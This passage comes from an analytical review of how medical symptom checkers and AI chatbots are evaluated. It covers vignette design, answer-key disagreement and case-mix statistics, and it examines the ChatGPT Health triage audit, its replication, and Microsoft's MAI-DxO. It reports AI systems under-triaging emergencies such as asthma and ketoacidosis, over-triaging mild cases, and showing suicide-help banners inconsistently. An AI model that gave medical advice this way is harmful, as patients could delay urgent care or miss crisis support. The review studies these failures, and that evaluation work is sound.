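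The paper's main experiment used 100 vignettes, all about conditions that Babylon's system already covered. GPs, including some Babylon employees, played the patients, and seven other GPs played the doctors. The system included the right condition in its list of possible diagnoses 80% of the time, and the doctors did so in 84% of cases on average. Its triage advice was at least as urgent as the case required 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the doctors.

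The doctors had to choose their diagnoses from Babylon's list of conditions. This stopped the judge from telling whose answers were whose, but it also kept the doctors from suggesting anything the system did not cover. The paper calls the judge independent, but according to its acknowledgements, the judge had helped to write the cases. The judge rated 83% of the system's lists of diagnoses acceptable. Two GPs who worked for Babylon accepted only 52% and 53%, and all three rated the doctors higher on average.

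The informatics researcher Enrico Coiera pointed out another problem within days, in *Paper Review* (2018). One participant, Doctor B, did far worse than the others and saw more cases than any of them, which may have lowered the doctors' average. Without Doctor B, the average rises from 84% to 87%. Babylon replied, correctly, that its system would still be similar to two of the remaining doctors.

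Fraser, Coiera and Wong objected in a letter to the Lancet, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (2018), that doctors had entered the data instead of lay users. Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018) quotes their conclusion that the study was not convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system "might perform significantly worse". Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, answered that the paper had never claimed superiority in natural settings and had called for larger studies with real patients. The paper was more careful than the publicity. Its results are consistent with near-parity on cases that suited the system, but they provide little evidence of how the chatbot would perform for people using it in the company's GP at Hand app.

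Babylon later filed bankruptcy petitions for two US subsidiaries, Digital Health reported. The filings aren't evidence about the chatbot's accuracy, since companies with accurate products fail too.

### Cases from real patients

Textbook cases often contain facts that a patient at home could not know. About 30 of the 45 cases used by Semigran and colleagues include findings from a physical examination or a test. The shortened versions typed into symptom checkers leave out many of these findings, but someone with medical knowledge has already decided which symptoms matter.

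Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, took their cases from people who were deciding what to do. They collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 on a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions. They drew posts at random until they had 45 cases with roughly the mix of symptoms that people enter into checkers, rejecting unsuitable posts, such as those by people who had already seen a doctor. They corrected typing errors and units but otherwise kept the patients' words. Two physicians then agreed on how urgent each case was.

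Kopka and colleagues gave the new cases to 12 symptom checkers, five chatbots and 198 laypeople, and compared the results with those for the older cases. The checkers' triage accuracy was 68% on the new cases and 49% on the old ones. The chatbots scored 68% and 58%, and the laypeople 62% and 61%.

It would be natural to conclude that AI copes better with patients' own words than with textbook prose, but most of the chatbots' gain comes from the case mix. The old set has 15 cases at each level of urgency. The published percentages imply that the new one has two emergencies, 30 cases that need a doctor less urgently and 13 that need only self-care. On the old cases, the chatbots were right about 66.7% of emergencies, 88.0% of the less urgent cases and 18.7% of self-care cases. If they had done exactly as well at each level on the new set, their overall accuracy would have been

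(2 × 66.7% + 30 × 88.0% + 13 × 18.7%) ÷ 45 = 67.0%.

They actually scored 67.6%. The table gives the same calculation for the other groups and for a hypothetical adviser who tells everyone to see a doctor, but not urgently.

| Triage accuracy | Old cases | Old results, reweighted to the new mix | Real patients' cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers | 49% | 52% | 68% |
| Chatbots | 58% | 67% | 68% |
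| Laypeople | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| Same advice for everyone | 33% | 67% | 67% |

The imaginary adviser does about as well as the chatbots on the new cases, for much the same reason. The chatbots gave the right advice in 95% of the cases that needed a doctor less urgently, but in only 6% of those that needed self-care. Their overall score of 68% is therefore very weak evidence of whether they could distinguish patients who needed different levels of care.

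Only the symptom checkers gained much more than the change in the mix of cases would predict, and patients' wording may not be the reason. Two students entered the new cases, and Kopka and colleagues counted a case as correct if either student got the right answer. The old results came from Schmieding's 2020 test, in which one research assistant entered the cases. The apps also had three years to change between the two tests.

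The choice of cases also affected which checker ranked highest. On a measure that adjusts for the difficulty of the cases each checker answered, Drugs.com came first among the 12 checkers on the old cases but tied for seventh on the new ones. Symptomate rose from a tie for eleventh to a tie for third.

Newly collected cases are also better for testing chatbots. Semigran and colleagues' vignettes and answers have been public since 2015, so they may be in a language model's training data, and a high score could reflect memorization.

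### When doctors disagree with the answer key

In *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022) tested how much a score depends on who sets the answers. GPs affiliated with the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote 139 vignettes with answers. Three other GPs then worked through the vignettes without seeing the answers.

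The case writers had marked 32 of the cases as needing urgent care. The three GPs chose urgent care for 45, 38 and 83. Part of the gap between the GPs and the writers arose because the writers had set the urgency by the most likely diagnosis, while the GPs were told to use the most severe one. That can't explain why one GP chose urgent care about twice as often as the other two, since all three had the same instructions.

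El-Osta and colleagues then merged the two sets of answers and rescored Healthily, a free symptom checker. Healthily's maker had funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis. The checker's triage accuracy rose from 43% with the original answers to 62% with the merged ones, although its advice had not changed.

The answer key probably accounts for only part of that increase. Tests recorded as having no triage advice, which counted as wrong, fell from 127 of 556 to 14, and a new answer key should not affect whether the checker gave an answer. Among the tests with an answer, accuracy rose from 56% (241 of 429) to 63% (344 of 542), which is still enough to change the ranking of products with similar scores.

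The paper's safety figure also needs correcting. The paper reports that Healthily's advice was unsafe 28.6% of the time, which is the sum of 4.3% of the primary care cases and 24.3% of the urgent ones. Those percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added. The paper's own counts give 48 cases of under-triage in 556 tests, or 8.6%. More worryingly, Healthily advised less than urgent care in 33 of the 136 urgent cases.

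El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are largely unsuitable for measuring symptom checkers' performance. Their results support the narrower conclusion that auditors should have several doctors answer each vignette independently and publish how much the doctors disagree. If doctors split evenly between two answers, marking a symptom checker wrong for giving one of them measures whether it agrees with the person who wrote the answer key.

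### The person who types

El-Osta and colleagues also had six people enter the same 139 cases into Healthily. None had medical training, and all were told to assume, for example, that the patient did not smoke and was not pregnant. The researchers used kappa to measure how consistently the six got the same triage advice. Kappa is 0 when results agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.48 overall and 0.29 for urgent cases, where inconsistent advice could do the most harm.

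Kopka and colleagues' two students got different results too. When one student entered the cases, 74% of the checkers' errors were over-triage, compared with 53% when the other did. The figure for the old cases was 57%, so the checkers appeared more cautious with real patients' cases in the first student's results and less cautious in the second's.

*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used cases based on reports of real triage mistakes, which is a good way to find dangerous ones, but physicians entered them into the app. The paper acknowledges that physicians are more likely than patients to fill gaps in a case correctly and may understand the app's terms better. The score may therefore be closer to the best the app can do than to what patients would get from it.

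Having more people enter the cases would help, because a thousand cases entered by one person still reflect that person's way of describing pain. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), researchers at Healthily and Semmelweis University in Budapest, warn in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* that vignette studies have so few testers that accuracy alone may be an unreliable measure of a checker.

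### Newer audits and rare emergencies

The chatbots that Kopka and colleagues tested in November 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, so their scores should not be used to judge today's systems. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* compares versions of ChatGPT on 45 cases from real people who had asked for advice online. That set also has only two emergencies, as expected if the set reflects how rare emergencies are among such people. A version that missed both could still score 96%, so overall accuracy on these cases is almost useless for judging whether a chatbot is safe in an emergency.

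*Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* compared four checkers, including Babylon's, with primary care physicians on 51 vignettes chosen to resemble a GP's on-call day. Fourteen of the vignettes were emergencies. When two people each entered the vignettes into the checker Ada, it recognised 13 of the 14 emergencies for both of them and correctly classified 33 or 34 of the other 37 cases, depending on who entered them. As a group, the checkers did not differ significantly from the physicians in recognising emergencies, but with only 14 emergencies the study could easily have missed a real difference.

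*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* notes that a random sample of real patients may omit rare but critical conditions and include many similar common ones. Auditors can instead include far more emergencies than occur naturally, report accuracy separately for each level of urgency, and weight the results to match the people who will use the system. The Mount Sinai audit of ChatGPT Health also used written cases, but to test a much newer product.

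## The ChatGPT Health triage audit and its replication

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. The company said the tool was meant to support patients, not to diagnose or treat them, but that it could advise them how urgently to see a clinician. Two days later, a Mount Sinai team began pasting descriptions of invented patients into it. They found that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, and national news outlets soon repeated the figure.

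For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood results. They ran each of the 60 resulting vignettes 16 times, for a total of 960 runs, each in a new conversation. Across the runs they varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and whether someone had offered false reassurance or raised a false alarm.

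The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its reasoning briefly and choose one letter, even if it would normally have asked clarifying questions. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. The three physicians who set the answers accepted only one letter for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half. The 52% comes from the half with a single right answer.

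| Right answer | Vignettes | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 8 | 35% | 65% | not possible |
| B: within weeks | 8 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| D: emergency department | 4 | 48% | not possible | 52% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this pattern to a tendency to choose ratings near the middle of the scale, perhaps because very mild and very severe cases are rare in the training data. They did not test that explanation.

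### Two patients behind the 52%

Only four vignettes had D as the single right answer, and they describe two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the count for each version, along with four classic emergencies that the team tested separately.

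| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

The first four rows add up to 33 errors in 64 responses, or 51.6%. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. In all 33, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

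The asthma patient's test results included a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide, which is a bad sign in someone who is breathing hard because fast breathing should lower it. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health correctly called this an early sign of poor ventilation, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. All five errors on diabetic ketoacidosis occurred in the version with laboratory results, and in several explanations ChatGPT Health described normal potassium or kidney readings as reassuring. Without those results, it recommended the emergency department every time.

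Pooling all six scenarios gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. That figure also has problems. The team ran the classic cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. The team added these cases only after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, and it chose textbook examples, which are likely to be the easiest.

The headline under-triage rate also depends on the answer key, even if ChatGPT Health's responses stay the same. In 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, the physicians accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health chose C in 73% of its responses to these scenarios, and each C counted as correct. If the physicians had also accepted C for the asthma patient, diabetic ketoacidosis would have been the only strict emergency left, and the under-triage rate would have been 5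 in 32, or 16%. If they had instead required D in all 12 of the other scenarios, the rate would have been about 70%.

### Changing the mix of emergencies

The gap between 52% and 17% follows from a general formula for case mix:

overall rate = sum of (share of each case type × rate for that type).

ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in 100% of responses to the classic emergencies and 48.4% of responses to the other two. If half of all emergencies were classic, its rate of correct triage would be

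0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 48.4% = 74%.

If nine-tenths were classic, it would be

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 48.4% = 95%.

The 52% figure also weights asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis equally. The under-triage rate for the pair would be 23% if there were nine cases of diabetic ketoacidosis for every case of asthma, and 80% if the proportions were reversed.

Nobody has published the real mix of emergencies that people bring to ChatGPT Health. In the study's *Peer Review File*, released by *Nature Medicine*, one anonymous reviewer pointed out that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. That could make the audit more relevant, because people with unmistakable symptoms may be the quickest to call for help, which would leave the chatbot with a larger share of the doubtful cases. But two patients are too few to represent all the doubtful cases.

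Other audits have the same problem. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models were 89% accurate overall, but cautions that this score may not carry over to settings where emergencies are rare, because half of its 50 vignettes described patients who needed immediate emergency care.

### How much 64 responses are worth

The team asked almost the same question in all 16 runs of each vignette, varying only four details. Of these, only the false reassurance or alarm had a statistically significant effect, and only where the physicians had accepted two letters. In those vignettes, it raised the share of responses that differed from the usual answer from 3% to 13%. With or without it, 40 responses differed in total, 21 towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Race and sex had no significant effect, although the data were too sparse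 to rule out a meaningful difference.

When responses come in clusters of similar ones, statisticians use the design effect to work out how much information they carry:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of responses per vignette, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between responses to the same vignette. ρ is 0 if those responses are no more alike than responses to different vignettes, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

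With m = 16 and an illustrative ρ of 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.7 = 11.5, so the 64 emergency responses have an effective sample size of 64 ÷ 11.5, or about six. Estimating ρ from the counts for the four vignettes gives roughly 0.6, and the effective sample size is still about six.

If all 64 responses were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would put the under-triage rate for emergencies like these between 39% and 64%. With six independent responses, the range is roughly 10% to 93%, and the formula is unreliable for so small a sample. A thousand more runs would barely help, because they would measure very precisely how ChatGPT Health responds to these two patients without showing how it responds to other patients.

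Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for the clustering in their statistical tests. A reviewer still objected that a model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations do not affect its output. The team agreed and replied that the total reflects the experiment's design, not 960 independent clinical scenarios.

In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health gave the same questionable advice in 28 of 32 attempts, and the team published the prompts and responses so that others could check them. Like a good case report, this is strong evidence of how ChatGPT Health handled one dangerous situation in January 2026, but we can infer only a little from it about how often it would mishandle emergencies in general.

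### The objection to the forced letter

OpenAI objected to how the team prompted ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson argued that people use it in conversations where they can answer follow-up questions and add context, and that it was not designed to give a triage recommendation from a single prompt, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). Another spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios."

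OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but two of the journal's reviewers had raised similar points before publication. One wrote that real users would send long, unstructured messages, and that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled such messages. The other did not think the prompts were typical of what a patient would write, and suggested letting the model answer freely and then sorting its answers into the four levels.

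The team kept the lettered answer choices, replying that a fixed set of answers made the results reproducible and left less room for interpretation afterwards. It acknowledged that it had tried only one style of prompt and added the forced choice to the paper's list of limitations. It also argued that the vignettes' clean and complete information should make the task easier, so performance with real users' incomplete messages was "unlikely to be superior."

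The audit's results do not consistently support that argument, though it is plausible. Removing the test results made ChatGPT Health slightly worse on asthma and better on diabetic ketoacidosis. A real conversation would also let the system ask for whatever was missing. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, gave Healthcare Brew a better reason for the audit. He said people with limited access to care will use the tool this way whatever its maker intends, so someone should find out where it fails.

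### Two attempts to separate the format from the model

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested the objection directly. They wrote 17 scenarios, including an asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, and gave them to five leading models. In one experiment, they changed only the format of the answer to the asthma case. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two of Google's Gemini models improved just as much, while two of Anthropic's Claude models were right every time in both formats.

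Another check in the same study gives reason to doubt that the forced letter answers caused the failures and that ordinary conversation would remove them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the Mount Sinai team's symptoms-only asthma prompts, which still required a letter answer, and it chose the emergency department in all 16 variants. Claude Opus 4.6, which had made no errors on the other asthma patient, chose it in only 7 of 16. A model's result on one description of an asthma attack did not reliably predict its result on another.

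Fraile Navarro and colleagues then did a more faithful replication. They took 60 of the original vignettes, in the version with no false reassurance or obstacles to care, and ran each one twice on six models. They also rewrote the vignettes in a patient's language, keeping all the facts. They tested both wordings in two formats, one that required the model to answer with a letter and one that let it answer in free text. Two other AI models read the free-text answers and assigned each a letter.

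| Wording and answer format | Accuracy on all vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84% | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 79% | 50% |

The 17% here is 8 errors in 48 responses, and its match with the pooled figure of 33 in 192 is a coincidence. All eight errors were on the symptoms-only asthma vignette. When the models had to choose a letter, they always sent the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis to the emergency department, with both wordings.

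Free text produced the highest rate of under-triage, the opposite of what the earlier asthma experiment had suggested. Much of the difference comes from converting the free-text answers into letter ratings. When the diabetic patient gave only symptoms, the models typically answered that it looked like ketoacidosis. They advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The AI judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often rated this advice C. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was rated C. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe and appropriate.

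The earlier study had also changed several things at once when it compared exam-style prompts with natural ones, and its shortest patient messages left out most of the measurements. With the facts held constant, natural messages no longer had an advantage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now write that their previous claim that natural interaction rescues triage does not hold in general, and they have narrowed the paper's title and conclusions. The format still matters a great deal, but whether it makes a model look better or worse depends on the patient and the scoring.

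Their design cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring, because each model gave a fresh response in each format and may have recommended something different. A companion paper, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), used the same vignettes to study the internal workings of models whose weights are public. According to Fraile Navarro and colleagues' summary, internal features linked to medicine respond to the patient's story in both formats but are inactive when the model picks a letter. That suggests the format affects how the model answers rather than how it reads the case.

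Neither study tested ChatGPT Health, which was not available to the team in Australia. They tested general models through the interface that software developers use, whereas ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, according to the Mount Sinai team's log. The replication's 17% also can't fairly be compared with the original 52%, because the replication left out 15 of the 16 variants. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four prompts that the replication used, which is not meaningfully different from 17%. The replication therefore weakens the claim that leading models miss half of all emergencies, but does not show that OpenAI's product was safe.

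The two teams' results agree on the symptoms-only asthma patient. With the original prompt, the six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs, and ChatGPT Health did so in 1 of 16. The teams still disagree about the right answer. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send this patient to the emergency department, but the physician who reviewed cases for the replication did not agree that it was the only acceptable answer. The judgment of three physicians working from guidelines carries more weight than that of one, but all three also co-wrote the original study. A larger outside panel could settle the question with little effort.

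A fairer test would let the system ask questions. By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers in the replication gave advice that depended on something the model had not been told, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model gets the same information if it asks for it, and scoring only the final advice. Having real people ask the questions would be an even harder test, because they may not know which symptoms matter.

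Newer models still sometimes under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. The questions and answer key were different, so these results don't measure how much OpenAI's models have improved since January.

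### Over-triage and the suicide alerts

ChatGPT Health over-triaged much more often than it under-triaged, although the headline figure gives the impression that it plays illness down. Across the 480 responses to vignettes with a single right answer, it was too cautious 119 times and not cautious enough 43 times.

ChatGPT Health over-triaged patients who could safely have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses (65%). Most of these responses advised a routine appointment, and none sent the patient to the emergency department. The rate was 95% when the patient gave only symptoms and 34% when test results were included. This difference matters because most people at home have no test results to type in. Mount Sinai's announcement omitted the 65% figure and did not mention that the emergency figure was based on two patients.

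Some of this caution is easy to defend. One of the home-care patients is a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, whom ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 31 of 32 responses. Another patient has sudden weakness on one side of the face from Bell's palsy, which is not an emergency but can look like a stroke. The physicians wanted a doctor to see this patient within 24 to 48 hours, but ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in 22 of 32 responses. Still, across millions of users, unnecessary appointments would take up time that sicker patients need.

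The audit also tested a safeguard that the 52% figure does not cover. When a user describes suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner headed "Help is available", with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The team used the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results.

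A reviewer asked whether this would happen with other patients, so the team added five scenarios, bringing the total to seven, each in two versions. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and at least once for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. The objection to forced letters is weaker here, because the banner is separate from the triage answer, and normal blood results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The vignettes are still not real conversations, so the audit cannot show how often the banner fails to appear in ordinary use.

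Ramaswamy and colleagues go further and call the alerts "paradoxically inverted", meaning they appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk. The evidence for that is thin. By the supplement's classification, the alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to patients who had identified a method of suicide, and in 25 of 128 (20%) to those who had not. The team also told reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the alerts and clinical severity. Even if the alerts are erratic rather than inverted, a user in danger cannot count on seeing one.

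## AI against doctors on written and simulated cases

The Mount Sinai team scored ChatGPT Health against an answer key, and no doctors took the same test. Other studies give doctors and AI systems the same cases, and the AI often scores higher, sometimes by a wide margin. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers chose the cases, what information they withheld from the doctors, who had already written up the patient's case, and whether the cases could have been in the AI's training data.

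### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

In October 2026, the journal Science published Microsoft's test of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83.2% of 304 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine, and generalist physicians who could consult reference materials solved 36.1%. On 325 records of emergency department admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%.

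MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model play five doctors who argue with one another. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Science paper, describes their roles. One doctor ranks the most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work.

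In this test, the doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. An ordinary vignette gives all the facts at once. A separate AI, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals only what it is asked for. Another AI grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. The human doctors used the same chat window as the AI.

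In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO's instructions, the system asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795. The question worked because the gatekeeper answers truthfully, whereas a real patient might have denied drinking it.

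AI asked questions, answered them and graded the diagnoses, so the test could have gone wrong in several ways. Nori and colleagues checked the obvious ones. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. Microsoft's own physicians also regraded 112 diagnoses, half from the AI and half from doctors. They disagreed with the AI judge on five, and thought it had graded four of those too strictly. So few errors can't explain a gap of 47 percentage points.

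The gatekeeper's invented test results are harder to check. In pilot runs, doctors and models often ordered tests that the published case did not mention, and the reply "Not Available" gave them a hint that they were pursuing the wrong line of investigation. The gatekeeper now makes up a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Because it has access to the diagnosis, its invented results probably include fewer false alarms and borderline readings than real ones. The doctors received the same kind of results, but a system that orders more tests may gain more from them.

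### What the doctors had to do without

The 2025 version tested 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, 17 of them in primary care and four in general hospital medicine. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because the NEJM cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case and got 20% right. The best physician got 41% right.

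For the Science paper, Microsoft also tested generalists who could use textbooks and web searches. They scored 36%, compared with 22% for generalists without reference materials, according to 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, access to references cut MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47, or by nearly a quarter, and the rest of the lead has other causes. Web access could also have inflated the doctors' score if any of them found the published case.

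The doctors still had no colleagues to consult. In practice a family doctor would refer a patient like this to a specialist, and no single physician knows every field that the NEJM cases cover. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on where the patient is treated. Specialists are readily available at a large teaching hospital, where the NEJM cases originate, so beating a lone generalist is little evidence that the AI would improve care there. In a remote clinic with one generalist and a poor connection to the nearest specialist, the comparison is fair, and the AI's win matters a great deal.

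### Hard cases and remembered answers

Microsoft used 304 consecutive NEJM cases published between 2017 and 2025, so its researchers did not pick the ones that suited their system. But the journal's editors had chosen difficult and instructive cases to publish.

Those cases could also have been in the models' training data, since people may have copied articles from behind the journal's paywall. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases until they had finished designing MAI-DxO. Most of the 56 appeared after the tested models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. This is good evidence that it was reasoning about the 2025 cases rather than recalling them. But newer models may have trained on the same 56 cases, so researchers need new cases to test each generation of models.

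The emergency records partly address the concern about unusual cases. They come from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified hospital records. According to *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), its emergency section covers about 425,000 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. Researchers need credentials to open the records used in Microsoft's test, so it is less likely, though still possible, that a model trained on them.

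On these more typical patients the doctors did better, the AI did slightly worse, and the gap shrank from 47 points to 34, which is still large. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on the underlying model and that MAI-DxO contributes little in emergency cases. The simulated panel may therefore contribute less to the scores than the model that simulates it. The 2025 figures for the NEJM cases also suggest this, since o3 scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% with the standard panel.

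The emergency cases still don't represent everyone who goes to an emergency department, because they describe patients the hospital admitted. On the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the records as closer in form to discharge summaries. A doctor writes a discharge summary at the end of a stay, usually knowing what was wrong, and leaves out much that turned out not to matter. An AI that asks questions about such a record gets facts that someone has already sorted with the answer in mind.

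### Emergency patients, one stage at a time

Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard and Beth Israel avoided much of that problem by using the record as it stood during the visit. Their study of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, appeared in Science in April 2026. Most of their experiments used written cases, but one used the charts of real emergency patients, 76 of them according to M3 Global Research.

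The team took each patient's record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency physician saw them, and when the hospital admitted them. At each point, o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine listed possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they usually said they could not tell.

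At the first stage, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for the physicians (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*). A preprint of the study, based on 79 patients, has slightly different figures and shows how the gap changed as more information became available.

| Stage of the visit (preprint, 79 patients) | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
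|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's assessment | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| Admission to hospital | 80% | 76% | 68% |

The model's lead was largest when the least information was available. By the time patients were admitted, it led the better doctor by only three patients out of 79. Even the early lead, 67% to 55% on 76 patients, is uncertain, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, although comparing results patient by patient could narrow it. The study also included only two doctors, whose scores differed by up to ten points, so another pair might have beaten o1 or lost by more.

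This design deals with several objections. The patients were not chosen for a journal, their records were not on the public internet for o1 to memorise, and the text was as messy as in practice. In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, says, "We didn't preprocess the data at all". He had thought the experiment would not work that well.

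A nurse had looked at the patient, chosen which complaints to record and measured the vital signs. At the second stage, an emergency physician had added an assessment, which may contain that physician's own suspicions, so o1 was partly relying on a doctor's work. The two doctors in the comparison had the same notes but could not see the patient. This removed an advantage doctors have at the bedside, because the notes may not convey that someone is grey and sweating.

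Naming the eventual diagnosis is only part of an emergency physician's job in the first few minutes. It is more urgent to work out whether something could soon kill the patient. A doctor who writes "chest pain, rule out heart attack" and orders the right test may score lower than a model that correctly guesses the final diagnosis, even though the patient is equally safe.

*Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a systematic review, found that some studies use the final diagnosis in patients' records as the reference standard. These studies measure how early a model can predict what doctors later concluded. That is a useful skill, but if the hospital never found the true disease, a model that suspected it is marked wrong.

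### Longer lists score higher

epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that o1 also worked through 143 NEJM conference cases. By the preprint's count, the right diagnosis was somewhere on its list in 78% of them, but in first place in only 52%, a gap much like the one that Semigran and colleagues found for symptom checkers.

Giving credit for a correct diagnosis ranked below first favours the models, because they tend to write longer lists than doctors do. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, seven older models offered an average of 4.4 to 5.6 possible diagnoses per case, while experienced gastroenterologists offered 1.4. If a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list counts, the models have three to four times as many chances. A long list can help a doctor who is stuck,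 but a patient reading it alone may not get much help from one right diagnosis among four wrong ones.

MAI-DxO must give a single final diagnosis, so its score does not have this weakness. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard, who found that leading models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at listing the possibilities beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with o1's early lead in the emergency department, though both results could be right because the two studies used different cases and scoring.

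### The GPT-4 trials

Some of the o1 experiments reused cases from two earlier randomised trials of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest as measures of AI, but people still cite the first as proof that involving doctors makes AI perform worse.

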